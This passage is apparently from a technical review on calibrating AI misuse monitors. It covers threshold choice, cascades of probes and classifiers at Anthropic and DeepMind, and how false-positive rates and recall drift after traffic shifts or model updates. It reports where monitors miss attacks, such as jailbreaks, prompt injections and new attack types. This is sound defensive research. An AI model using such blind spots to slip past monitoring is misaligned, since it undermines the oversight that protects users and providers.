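A provider that cannot agree on the costs of errors can cap the false-positive rate and catch as much harm as possible under the cap. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) recommends this approach for medical screening, where false alarms cause anxiety and pain that are hard to quantify. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, solve problems with capped error rates by using cost-based methods, relying on a mathematical link between the two approaches.

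Because of this link, every cap on the false-positive rate implies a ratio for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the stronger detector's threshold is 3.09, where the likelihood ratio is about 78. With a prevalence of one in 100,000, that threshold is optimal if a miss is about 1,300 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is 10,000 times as bad should find a 0.1% cap too strict. A provider can check a cap this way even if nobody would have agreed to the implied ratio beforehand.

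Review capacity is often the easiest limit to state. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) assume that a provider has a fixed budget for false positives and look for the monitor and threshold that catch the most harm within it. They report recall with a false-positive rate below 10%. This limit is useful for comparing monitors, but a public service that operated at it would overwhelm its reviewers.

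If a provider has 200 reviewer-hours a day and each flag takes two minutes, reviewers can open 6,000 flags a day. With the stronger detector, they would find about 78 of the 100 harmful interactions. The last interaction they open has about a 1 in 700 chance of being harmful, so at that point finding one more takes about 23 hours of review. Managers may find it easier to decide whether one more case is worth 23 hours than to put a price on a miss. With twice the hours, reviewers would find only about six more cases.

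A capped system keeps the same threshold when prevalence changes. In contrast, if attacks become ten times as common, the cost rule lowers the required likelihood ratio from 10 to 1. The provider therefore has to reconsider the cap when it learns that attacks have become more common.

A flag can also come too late to prevent any harm. Pramod and colleagues count a detection only if the monitor's first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that completes the attack. If some flags arrive after an agent has sent out stolen data, the cost rule should likewise treat them as misses, because they don't prevent the harm.

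### How DeepMind weighted the errors

Kramár and colleagues gave each of Google DeepMind's Gemini probes the single threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false positives on harmless prompts about cybersecurity.

The weights of 50 and 5 apply to the false-positive rate and the miss rate. Because harmless interactions vastly outnumber harmful ones, the weights don't treat a single false alarm as ten times as bad as a single miss. A slightly lower threshold raises the false-positive rate and lowers the miss rate. This reduces the weighted total as long as the newly flagged scores are more than ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts. The weights therefore imply a likelihood-ratio cutoff of 10, the same as in the worked example. They are right if a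 miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm at a prevalence of one in 100,000, or about 100 times as bad at one in 1,000.

The low weight for security prompts may reflect their small share of traffic rather than less concern at DeepMind for each security user. If security prompts make up about 4% of harmless traffic, weights of 50 and 2 count every false alarm equally. If they make up only 1%, each false alarm on a security prompt counts about four times as much as one on an ordinary prompt. But the paper also says that occasionally flagging security prompts is acceptable. Its list of datasets includes no harmless security prompts in the validation data, so the weight of 2 affected the final test scores but not the threshold.

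People doing legitimate security work would get more false flags than other users. The probe that the team selected, which takes the highest average over ten-token windows, flagged 6.7% of short harmless security prompts and 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. If errors were independent, someone who sent twenty such security prompts a day would have about a 75% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 13% for someone who sent twenty ordinary prompts. The security prompts in the test were designed to resemble attacks, so the rate for everyday security work may be lower. The problem isn't specific to probes, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged 14.1% of the same security prompts.

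An earlier version of the study gave misses a weight of 1, which makes the likelihood-ratio cutoff 50 instead of 10. The team reports results for the same probe design under both weightings.

| Error rate | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Short harmless security prompts flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 1.6% |
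| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Attacks from automated testing missed | 42.5% | 69.6% |

With the lower weight, security users would see less than a third as many false alarms on short prompts, but the probe would miss about twice as many short attacks. The threshold explains only part of the difference, because the team also used the weighted error to choose among 100 trained copies of each probe.

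Kramár and colleagues raised the weight from 1 to 5 because they considered the miss rates too high. They also tried strict caps on false positives but found the results confusing, because the scores jumped whenever a probe crossed a cap. So they chose the weights to reach a balance they found acceptable, rather than deriving them from estimated costs. That is reasonable when nobody knows the costs, but another company should check what 50, 5 and 2 imply for its own traffic before copying them.

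### A threshold for each action

The harm a false alarm causes depends on the action the flag triggers. Suppose an interaction has probability p of being harmful, and the action prevents harm b if the interaction is harmful but causes harm h if it is harmless. The provider should take the action when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h. Logging an interaction causes almost no harm to a harmless user, so it can have a very low threshold.

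Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model is milder than a refusal. Anthropic calls it a far better experience for the user in its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. If a fallback is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal and prevents the same harm, the required likelihood ratio in the worked example falls from 10 to 1. If the weaker model still gives an attacker half as much help as Fable 5 would, the fallback prevents only half the harm and the required ratio rises to 2.

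When human review is available, the provider needs two thresholds. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works through a medical example in which a review costs 1, a false positive 5 and a miss 20. If p is the probability that a case is positive, passing it automatically costs 20p on average, which is less than a review when p is below 0.05. Flagging it automatically costs 5(1 − p) on average, which is less than a review when p is above 0.8. Cases between 0.05 and 0.8 go to a person. Without review, there would be a single threshold of 0.2, where passing and flagging cost the same. The calculation assumes calibrated probabilities and reviewers who make no mistakes.

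The same calculation shows why AI providers can't rely on human reviewers alone. Suppose a wrongful block costs 1, a miss 10,000 and a review 0.2. The provider should then block automatically when harm is at least 80% likely and send anything between 0.002% and 80% to review. With the stronger bell-curve detector, only 11% of harmful interactions would qualify for automatic blocking. Reviewers would spend about 5,000 hours a day reading about 149,000 harmless interactions. A second automatic detector can take over most of this work.

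Thresholds can also differ between groups of users. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals more permissive biology safeguards. If harmful requests are ten times rarer among verified users and a false alarm harms them five times as much, the required likelihood ratio is fifty times higher.

### How a cascade combines two detectors

In a cascade, a cheap first detector reads everything and passes suspicious interactions to a more accurate one. In the simplest version, the provider acts only if both flag the interaction. Write r₁ and f₁ for the first detector's recall and false-positive rate. Let r₂ and f₂ be the second detector's rates among the interactions that the first passes on. Then

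combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

These formulas don't assume that the detectors err independently, because r₂ and f₂ are the second detector's rates on escalated interactions only. If the detectors do err independently, r₂ and f₂ are also its rates on all traffic. The likelihood ratios of the two flags then multiply (*Agentic Security*, 2026).

Suppose the first detector flags 99% of harmful interactions and 10% of harmless ones, and the second flags 90% of harmful interactions and 0.1% of harmless ones. If they are independent, the cascade has a recall of 89.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. On 10 million interactions, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, but the first stage would escalate a million harmless interactions to the second.

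The first stage limits the recall of the whole cascade, because r₁ × r₂ can never exceed r₁. If the first detector misses 20% of attacks, a perfect second detector still leaves that 20% undetected. The first threshold should therefore be loose. Suppose escalating a harmless interaction is a thousandth as bad as refusing it, counting both the computation and the small risk of a wrongful refusal. If a miss is still as bad as 10,000 wrongful refusals and the second detector catches nearly everything escalated to it, the provider should escalate at a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or higher. The stronger bell-curve detector would then escalate about 20% of harmless traffic and miss fewer than one in a thousand harmful interactions.

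A second detector helps much less if it repeats the first one's mistakes. In the example with rates of 90% and 0.1%, suppose the second detector agrees with the first on a tenth of escalated interactions and judges the rest independently. It then flags about 91% of the escalated harmful interactions and 10% of the escalated harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio drops from 900 to 9. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that differs from the first in some important way, such as by using a model from another company, another type of evidence or a fixed rule that checks a property the first-stage model cannot fake.

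Two models from the same company can still work well together if one is much more capable. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested Claude models on legal contracts, some of which contained planted instructions for an AI system. Claude Haiku 4.5 read every document and passed those it flagged to the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This cascade had a recall of 90.0% with no false positives, and it cost 6.5 times less than running Opus on every document. On a separate set of harmless passages addressed to machines, it lowered the false-positive rate from 80% to zero.

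Flagging only the documents about which Haiku was at least 95% confident worked less well than using the second model. This stricter threshold lost some true detections, leaving recall at 84.4%, and still flagged 65% of the harmless passages addressed to machines. The second model could correct Haiku's false alarms without reducing recall. Neither approach could recover the planted instructions that Haiku had missed.

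### Cascades at Anthropic and DeepMind

Cunningham and colleagues built their first cascade from two language-model classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. They set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier tests. They set the second's so that it alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat. Since the cascade flags an interaction only if both classifiers do, it can't flag more than 0.1% of WildChat, however their errors overlap.

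About 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. Anthropic explains that many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a closer check, not a refusal. The later version replaced the first classifier with an activation probe, which escalated about 5.5% of traffic. For escalated interactions, the later version based its final decision on the average of the probe's and the second classifier's scores.

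| System | Traffic escalated | Production traffic refused | Compute, relative to the single classifier | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | none | 0.038% | 100% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two classifiers | about 10% | 0.036% | 19% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | about 5.5% | 0.050% | 2.3% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The two-classifier cascade cut computation 5.4-fold, and the version with a probe cut it more than 40-fold. The newer second-stage classifier alone reduced computation threefold, so adding the first stage contributed a further factor of about 1.8. The first classifier still had to process everything and used about 77% of the remaining computation, so replacing it with a probe that needs almost none made the reduction much larger.

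Testers found serious vulnerabilities no more often per attempt in the cascades than in the single classifier. But they found them sooner in the two-classifier cascade than in the single classifier, after 33 hours on average, and they found too few in any of the three systems for a reliable ranking. Out of 10 million interactions a day, the system with the probe would escalate about 550,000 and refuse 5,000. At two minutes per escalated interaction, human reviewers would need more than 18,000 hours a day.

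DeepMind's cascade has two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to a prompted Gemini model. Its false-positive rate is

share of harmless prompts above the upper threshold + (share in between × the Gemini model's false-positive rate on those)

The lower threshold limits recall, as the first stage does in Anthropic's system. The upper threshold saves computation on obvious attacks, but it also prevents the Gemini model from correcting the probe's most confident false alarms. A provider especially worried about wrongful blocks could raise the upper threshold or remove it.

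Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the prompts it scored lowest and highest, and sent those in between to a Gemini model for a second opinion. They chose the two thresholds separately because the best range for a second opinion may not be symmetrical when one kind of error is worse than the other. They started with Gemini judging every prompt, then moved prompts to the probe from both ends of the score range, beginning with those where the move added the least weighted error per Gemini call saved. A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the computing cost.

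Deferring about 8% of prompts to Flash gave the lowest error in the main results, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Deferring more increased the error, because Flash then overruled the probe on prompts the probe had classified correctly. The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weak, since the error bars overlap and the team used the test data to plot the best thresholds. The saving in computation is much larger, but it depends on how many of a provider's own prompts fall between the two thresholds.

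## How do fixed thresholds fail when the traffic or the model changes?

All the methods described so far use past interactions to set a threshold for new ones. The threshold may stay the same for months while a company launches its product in a new country, attackers try a new kind of request, or engineers replace the model that a probe reads.

At a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate depends only on how the detector scores harmless interactions, and recall only on how it scores harmful ones. Precision depends on both rates and on prevalence. Four kinds of change therefore have different effects.

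| What changes | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of harmless traffic | changes | same | changes |
| Prevalence of harm | same | same | changes |
| Form of harmful requests | same | changes | changes |
| Monitored model, or the detector itself | changes | changes | changes |

These changes often happen at the same time. A new product can bring in unfamiliar harmless requests and new kinds of misuse in the same week.

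### When harm becomes more common

In the first worked example, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flagged 90 harmful interactions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the number of harmful interactions rises from 100 to 1,000 a day, and the new ones look just like the earlier ones, the detector flags 900 of them and still flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 8.3%, although recall and the false-positive rate haven't changed. If the number of harmful interactions falls to 10, precision drops to 0.09%.

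This is one reason to define thresholds by their false-positive rate, as Berlin (2026) does for security software in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*.

In this example, a tenfold increase in attacks raises the number of flags by only 8%, so reviewers who read the flagged interactions would notice the change much sooner than someone who only counts them.

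### When the harmless traffic changes

The overall false-positive rate can change when the mix of users changes, even if each group's rate stays the same. Suppose security professionals send 2% of harmless traffic, and the detector flags 5% of it and 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.2%. If the security professionals' share grows to 10%, the overall rate rises to 0.59%, and reviewers get three times as many false alarms. Setting each group's threshold to give the same false-positive rate would prevent this.

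Karne also tested the seven monitors described earlier on harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which, like WildChat, is a large collection of chatbot conversations. Karne filtered both sets in the same way, but thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS prompts. On 10 million harmless interactions, that would raise the number of false alarms from 100,000 to between 200,000 and 360,000. About 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers where personal details had been removed. Either difference might have affected the scores.

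Karne then reset every threshold to flag 1% of LMSYS prompts. The new thresholds were so strict that they flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat, and every monitor missed more of the 344 softly worded harmful requests from the earlier test.

| Monitor | Missed at 1% on WildChat | Missed at 1% on LMSYS |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
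| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

The harmful requests were the same in both columns, but Qwen3Guard's recall on them fell from 29% to 4%. The monitors' ranking also changed, with WildGuard overtaking gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard moving from fifth place to third. A provider that chooses a detector from someone else's results at a 1% false-positive rate may therefore choose the wrong one for its own traffic.

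Thresholds set on curated examples can fail by a wider margin. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions, and then tested them on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless examples. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real users' prompts in one collection, depending on which of four language models it monitored. With only 200 prompts, sampling error alone would usually leave the rate between about 2% and 8%. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the rates closer to the target. It also showed that some detectors mostly missed certain kinds of attack despite a high AUROC.

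A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily protect against this problem. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, the stricter, calibrated threshold produced no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, it also cut recall from 11 of 19 harmful cases to one, so a provider would have lost most of its detections without getting the low false-positive rate. The email filters that Bista and colleagues tested across two sources had a milder version of the same problem.

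### New kinds of harmful request

A change in the harmful requests doesn't affect the false-positive rate, so a provider that checks its detector only on harmless interactions won't notice the change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data and ran it unchanged on the following months. The data contained 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. Over nine months, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

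The team then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% without new human labels. It worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so the detector still recognized most of each week's new ones. Piet and colleagues warn that this method fails when an attack is completely new. Their figures come from 2023, and they reconstructed part of the timeline from votes on a jailbreak-sharing website, so the pace of change may be quite different now.

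A detector with a fixed threshold can miss far more attacks of one type than of another. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published detectors of prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts from a standard test collection. With those thresholds fixed, the miss rate ranged from 1% to 97% depending on the detector and the type of attack. The missed attacks had average scores of 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them. The provider would need a detector that recognizes those attacks.

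Retraining a detector usually changes the scores it gives to harmless interactions, so the old threshold produces a different false-positive rate. An activation probe can have this problem even if nobody retrains it, because its input comes from the model it monitors, and changing that model can change the probe's scores.

### Sixteen model updates

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim measured how changing the monitored model affects a probe. They trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with an updated version and scored the same test prompts with the old probes and thresholds.

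The study covers 16 public updates in 18 test cells, each pairing an update with a dataset. Most of the nine cells in the first phase compare a base model, which only predicts text, with the version its developer trained to follow instructions. The nine in the second phase mostly compare successive releases or training stages of models that already follow instructions. Shire and Kim repeated every measurement with 1,000 different splits of the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets.

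The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine first-phase cells and two of the nine second-phase cells. In one other second-phase cell, it fell by more than half. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058.

| Update | New false-positive rate ÷ old | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
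| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false-alarm rate rose most in the first row, from 1.01% to 15.12%. At those rates, the number of false alarms on 10 million harmless interactions would rise from about 100,000 to 1.5 million. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the repeated divisions, so it differs slightly from 15.12/1.01.)

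Recall rose in all ten cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled. After such an update, the detector catches more harm, but the extra false alarms annoy users and overload reviewers. The update in the last row is more dangerous and harder to notice. Recall fell by half, but false alarms almost disappeared, which could look like an improvement.

The two phases can't show which kind of update does more damage, because they also differ in how the models received the prompts. In the first phase, even the instruct models read raw text without the formatting they normally get. Two of the three second-phase cells that failed, both doublings, are sensitive to such choices. When the probe read only the last position of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, one rose by less than a factor of two and the other fell by more than half. Four of the ten doublings were close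 enough to a factor of two that some divisions of the prompts put them below it. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that leading companies offer to the public.

In a more controlled test, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same Mistral base model on three datasets. The two datasets about safe behaviour disturbed the threshold much more than the one with general instructions. For the safety dataset that did not overlap with the test prompts, the average error in the false-positive rate, on a logarithmic scale, was more than five times as large as for the general-instruction dataset. Safety training may make a model react more strongly to anything that sounds risky, which would move harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side. The error was largest after only 25 training steps, so even a small update can make a fixed threshold unreliable.

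### Why the ranking survives

If an update adds the same amount to every score, or multiplies every score by the same positive number, the scores stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But some scores move across the threshold.

The earlier bell-curve detector, whose harmful scores average 2, shows how large the effect can be at its 1% threshold of 2.33.

| Effect of the update on every score | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
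|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Adds 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Subtracts 1 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |
| Multiplies by 1.3 | 3.7% | 58% | 0.92 |

Shire and Kim explain the real updates in the same way. Their two-moment model shifts and stretches the harmless prompts' old scores to match the mean and standard deviation observed after the update, then counts how many of the adjusted scores reach the old threshold. In the second phase, the predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 cells, which included several layers of each model. Many of those cells had barely changed, though. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the prediction was that accurate in 77%, compared with 41% with a shift alone, so the stretch matters as well.

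The model explains a change after it has happened and cannot predict one, because it needs the scores from the updated model.

When an update raises scores, the false-positive rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. If an update adds 1 to every score in the bell-curve example, a rate of 5% becomes about five times as high, a rate of 0.1% 18 times, and a rate of 0.001% about 55 times. The measurements show the same tendency. In all ten cells where the rate at least doubled at a 1% target, it rose by a smaller factor at a 5% target. For the Mistral update in the first row of the earlier table, the factor was 17.4 at the 1% target and 5.2 at the 5% target. Providers that screen for rare harm need very low false-positive rates, so they have the most reason to check those rates after an update.

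Changes in the prompts can also worsen a fixed threshold's performance before they worsen the detector's ranking. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, kept the model fixed and altered the prompts, for example by paraphrasing or translating them. They altered harmful and harmless prompts alike, so the alteration couldn't reveal which were harmful. Probability calibration and the old threshold's performance deteriorated before the AUROC, which measures ranking. They judged the threshold by F1, which combines precision and recall and depends on prevalence, so it doesn't directly show how the false-positive rate changed.

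### Checking a detector after an update

A provider that checks only the ranking will miss most of these failures. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, proposes two ranking criteria, under which a probe is stale if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. By the first criterion, compressing a model's weights to save memory made a probe stale in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning the model did so in 43% to 54%. These criteria find probes that can no longer separate harmful from harmless prompts, but none of Shire and Kim's 18 main cells met either one.

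Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 first-phase cells, one for each tested layer of each model. They counted a cell as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half. About 103 cells met this definition.

| Check after the update | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC drops by 0.05 or ends below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
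| Estimated false-positive rate doubles or halves | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counted false-positive rate doubles or halves | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The second and third checks use the harmless prompts that set the threshold. The provider runs them through the updated model and either measures the share that reach the threshold or estimates it from the mean and standard deviation of their scores, assuming a bell curve. Neither check needs new labels. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the update, found slightly more of the damage. But it also raised an alarm for about 24 of the 53 undamaged cells, compared with about five for the estimate.

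Counting false alarms is simpler and makes no assumption about the shape of the scores, but it needs many stored prompts when the target rate is low. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 0.001%, the provider would expect no false alarms before the update and might still see none after a fiftyfold increase. The bell-curve estimate uses every score, but at such a low rate it relies heavily on the curve being accurate far out in the tail.

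Comparing two models' internal activations does not reliably show whether a threshold set on one will work on the other. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure stayed above 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled.

### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the provider can rescore the same harmless prompts with the updated model and use those scores to set a new 1% threshold, leaving the probe as it is. In all nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

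Resetting the threshold after a model update did not always restore the old recall. For the update with the largest rise, recall was 40% before the update, 79% after it with the old threshold, and 35% after the reset. The extra detections had come from the old threshold being looser after the update. On a second dataset, the same update and reset lowered recall from 71% to 63%. In the other seven cases, recall after the reset was close to its old level or higher.

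Individual resets also vary around the average. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, the actual false-positive rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 100 prompts and a 5% target, it can be from about 2% to 10%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used that sample size and target to reset a probe's threshold after fine-tuning, and the false-positive rates on new prompts were between 4% and 9%.

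The same method works when a company retrains the detector. Berlin, who works at Cisco, converts each new version's scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. Programs that use the scores can then keep the same cutoffs across versions. In a test, a cutoff of 0.5 flagged 0.1005% of 139,315 legitimate card transactions that had not been used for calibration. The test used only one version of one detector, so it shows that the conversion was accurate, but not that it stays accurate across releases. A new version with much worse recall would still fit the scale perfectly, so Berlin recommends comparing versions' recall at the same false-positive rate before release.

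A repaired probe can rank interactions well and still have the wrong threshold. Duan converted the updated model's activations to match the old model's, which repaired all 111 stale probes in one set of tests, as judged by AUROC, a measure of ranking. When Shire and Kim tried this method on their nine first-phase cells, one version left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine, and another did so in six. A provider that repairs a probe this way still has to measure the probe's false-positive rate.

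Using unlabelled live traffic in place of stored harmless prompts is risky too. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the flagged share of traffic constant across an update. It worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful prompts took up more of the highest scores and pushed the threshold up. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%. A rise in prevalence doesn't affect the error rates of a fixed threshold, but it changed both rates here because the method set the threshold from the traffic's scores.

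Harmful interactions in the reference set can likewise prevent detection, so the provider must control what goes into it. The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic. If a provider's traffic has shifted from prompts like those in WildChat to prompts like those in LMSYS, resetting the threshold on WildChat-like prompts will restore the 1% rate only for the old kind of traffic.

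## What can still be guaranteed under distribution shift?

A conformal threshold keeps its false-positive rate only while new harmless traffic resembles the reference set. If the traffic has changed, but only by a known amount, a simple limit still holds. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. "The detector flags this interaction" describes one such set. If the provider set its threshold for a rate of a, and the distance between the old and new harmless traffic is e, then, as Bista and colleagues point out,

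new false-positive rate ≤ a + e

At a target false alarm rate of 5%, a shift of 1% hardly matters, because the rate can rise only to 6%. At a target of 0.1%, the same shift can raise the rate to 1.1%, which means 110,000 false alarms on 10 million interactions instead of 10,000. Such a shift can easily happen. For example, if a new product supplies 1% of harmless traffic and the detector flags every request to it, the rate rises to almost 1.1%.

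The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Bista and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify an email's source from its text with 97.7% accuracy, which means the sources overlap so little that the bound allows almost any false-positive rate. Yet the highest false-positive rate they reported in the cross-source tests described earlier was 2.1%, at a 1% target. The bound is loose because the total variation distance includes every change in the distribution, even those that don't move harmless interactions across the threshold and so don't affect the rate, and tightening it requires knowing more about what changed.

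### Weighting the reference set

If the provider knows how the mix of traffic has changed, it can make the old reference set resemble the new traffic. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each reference case a weight, w, equal to how common that kind of input is now divided by how common it was before. This is the density ratio. For a new interaction with score s, the p-value becomes

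p = (w_new + total weight of reference scores at or above s) / (w_new + total weight of all reference scores)

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 reference requests came from security professionals, whose share of harmless traffic has since grown from 2% to 10%. Each of their requests gets a weight of 10/2, or 5, and every other request gets 90/98, or 0.92. As in the earlier example, the detector flags 5% of the security requests and 0.1% of the rest, or 100 and 98 requests. The unweighted rate is therefore 0.2%, while the weighted rate is (100 × 5 + 98 × 0.92) / 100,000, or 0.59%, which is the rate in the new traffic. The provider can raise the threshold until the weighted rate is back to 0.2%, without labelling any new traffic.

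To prove that this works, Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the new interaction and the reference set as one pool. If the interactions are exchangeable, each member of the pool is equally likely to be the new one. After a shift, each member's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, so a weighted ranking restores the guarantee.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils. Their prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time on unchanged data, 82.2% after an artificial shift, and 90.8% after the same shift with weighting. The team knew the exact weights because it had created the shift.

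The method assumes that the weights are right and that harmless requests of each kind still look as they did before. It also assumes that the new traffic contains nothing that was impossible in the old traffic, since no weight can make up for missing examples. Large weights limit what the provider can flag, because the p-value can never be smaller than the new interaction's share of the total weight. With 100,000 reference requests and a 0.1% target, the provider can never flag a kind of request that has become more than about 100 times as common.

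### When estimated weights collapse

A provider usually has to estimate the weights. It can do this by training a model to tell reference interactions from recent ones and converting the model's probabilities into density ratios. Leong tried this on four safety classifiers, using logistic regression on each classifier's embeddings (the lists of numbers it computes for each text).

For three of the four, the weighting failed without warning. Leong had 300 reference examples and between 768 and 4,096 numbers per text, enough for the regression to separate old from new perfectly. The regression gave every reference example a near-zero probability of belonging to the new traffic, so every weight fell to 0.1, the minimum Leong allowed. Equal weights leave the ranking of the reference set unchanged. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is low when a few examples dominate.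 Because the weights were equal, it was the full 300, which normally looks healthy. Counting the weights at the minimum would have revealed the problem.

Leong then used principal component analysis to compress the embeddings to 32 numbers, which kept 82% to 91% of their variation. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that the labels the system accepted as plausible would include the true one in 90% of cases. On public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers instead of 32, the weights collapsed again for both models.

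These results don't show that weighting restores a false-positive rate. All the reference examples were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful, so more changed than the mix of inputs, which is what the method is designed to correct for. Leong also didn't measure how often the system accepted both labels. Accepting both would raise coverage without helping anyone decide.

### Weighted p-values and the false discovery rate

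Weighting can also break the guarantee of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH). Ordinary conformal p-values have the positive dependence that BH needs, but weighted ones may not. Jin and Candès found that BH with weighted p-values stayed within its target in all their experiments, but they could not say whether it always would.

Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proved that it does not. One counterexample has 80 reference cases, eight new cases and a 10% target, and its false discovery rate (FDR) is 11.4%. It needs extreme weights, the largest 137 times the smallest. Lim also proves an upper limit on the excess. As a share of the target, the excess is at most of the order of

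√(Bm / (nq))

when this quantity is small. Here B is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, m the number of new cases, n the number of reference cases and q the target. The limit is useful for a small batch and a large reference set. For 10 million interactions, 200,000 reference interactions, a 50% target and B = 5, the square root is about 22, and the upper limit on the FDR is above 100%.

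The largest excess in Lim's searches was about half the target, again with extreme weights, but the possible excess grows with the number of new cases. A provider that needs a proven limit can use a lower BH target Lim derives, the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, or Jin and Candès's selection method for weighted p-values.

### Calibrating on several sources

A provider that can't predict its future mix of traffic can collect a reference set from each source, such as each product or country, compute a threshold from each set, and use the highest. The expected false-positive rate is then within the target for every source and for any mixture of them, because a mixture's rate is a weighted average of the sources' rates. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops the same kind of guarantee for prediction sets.

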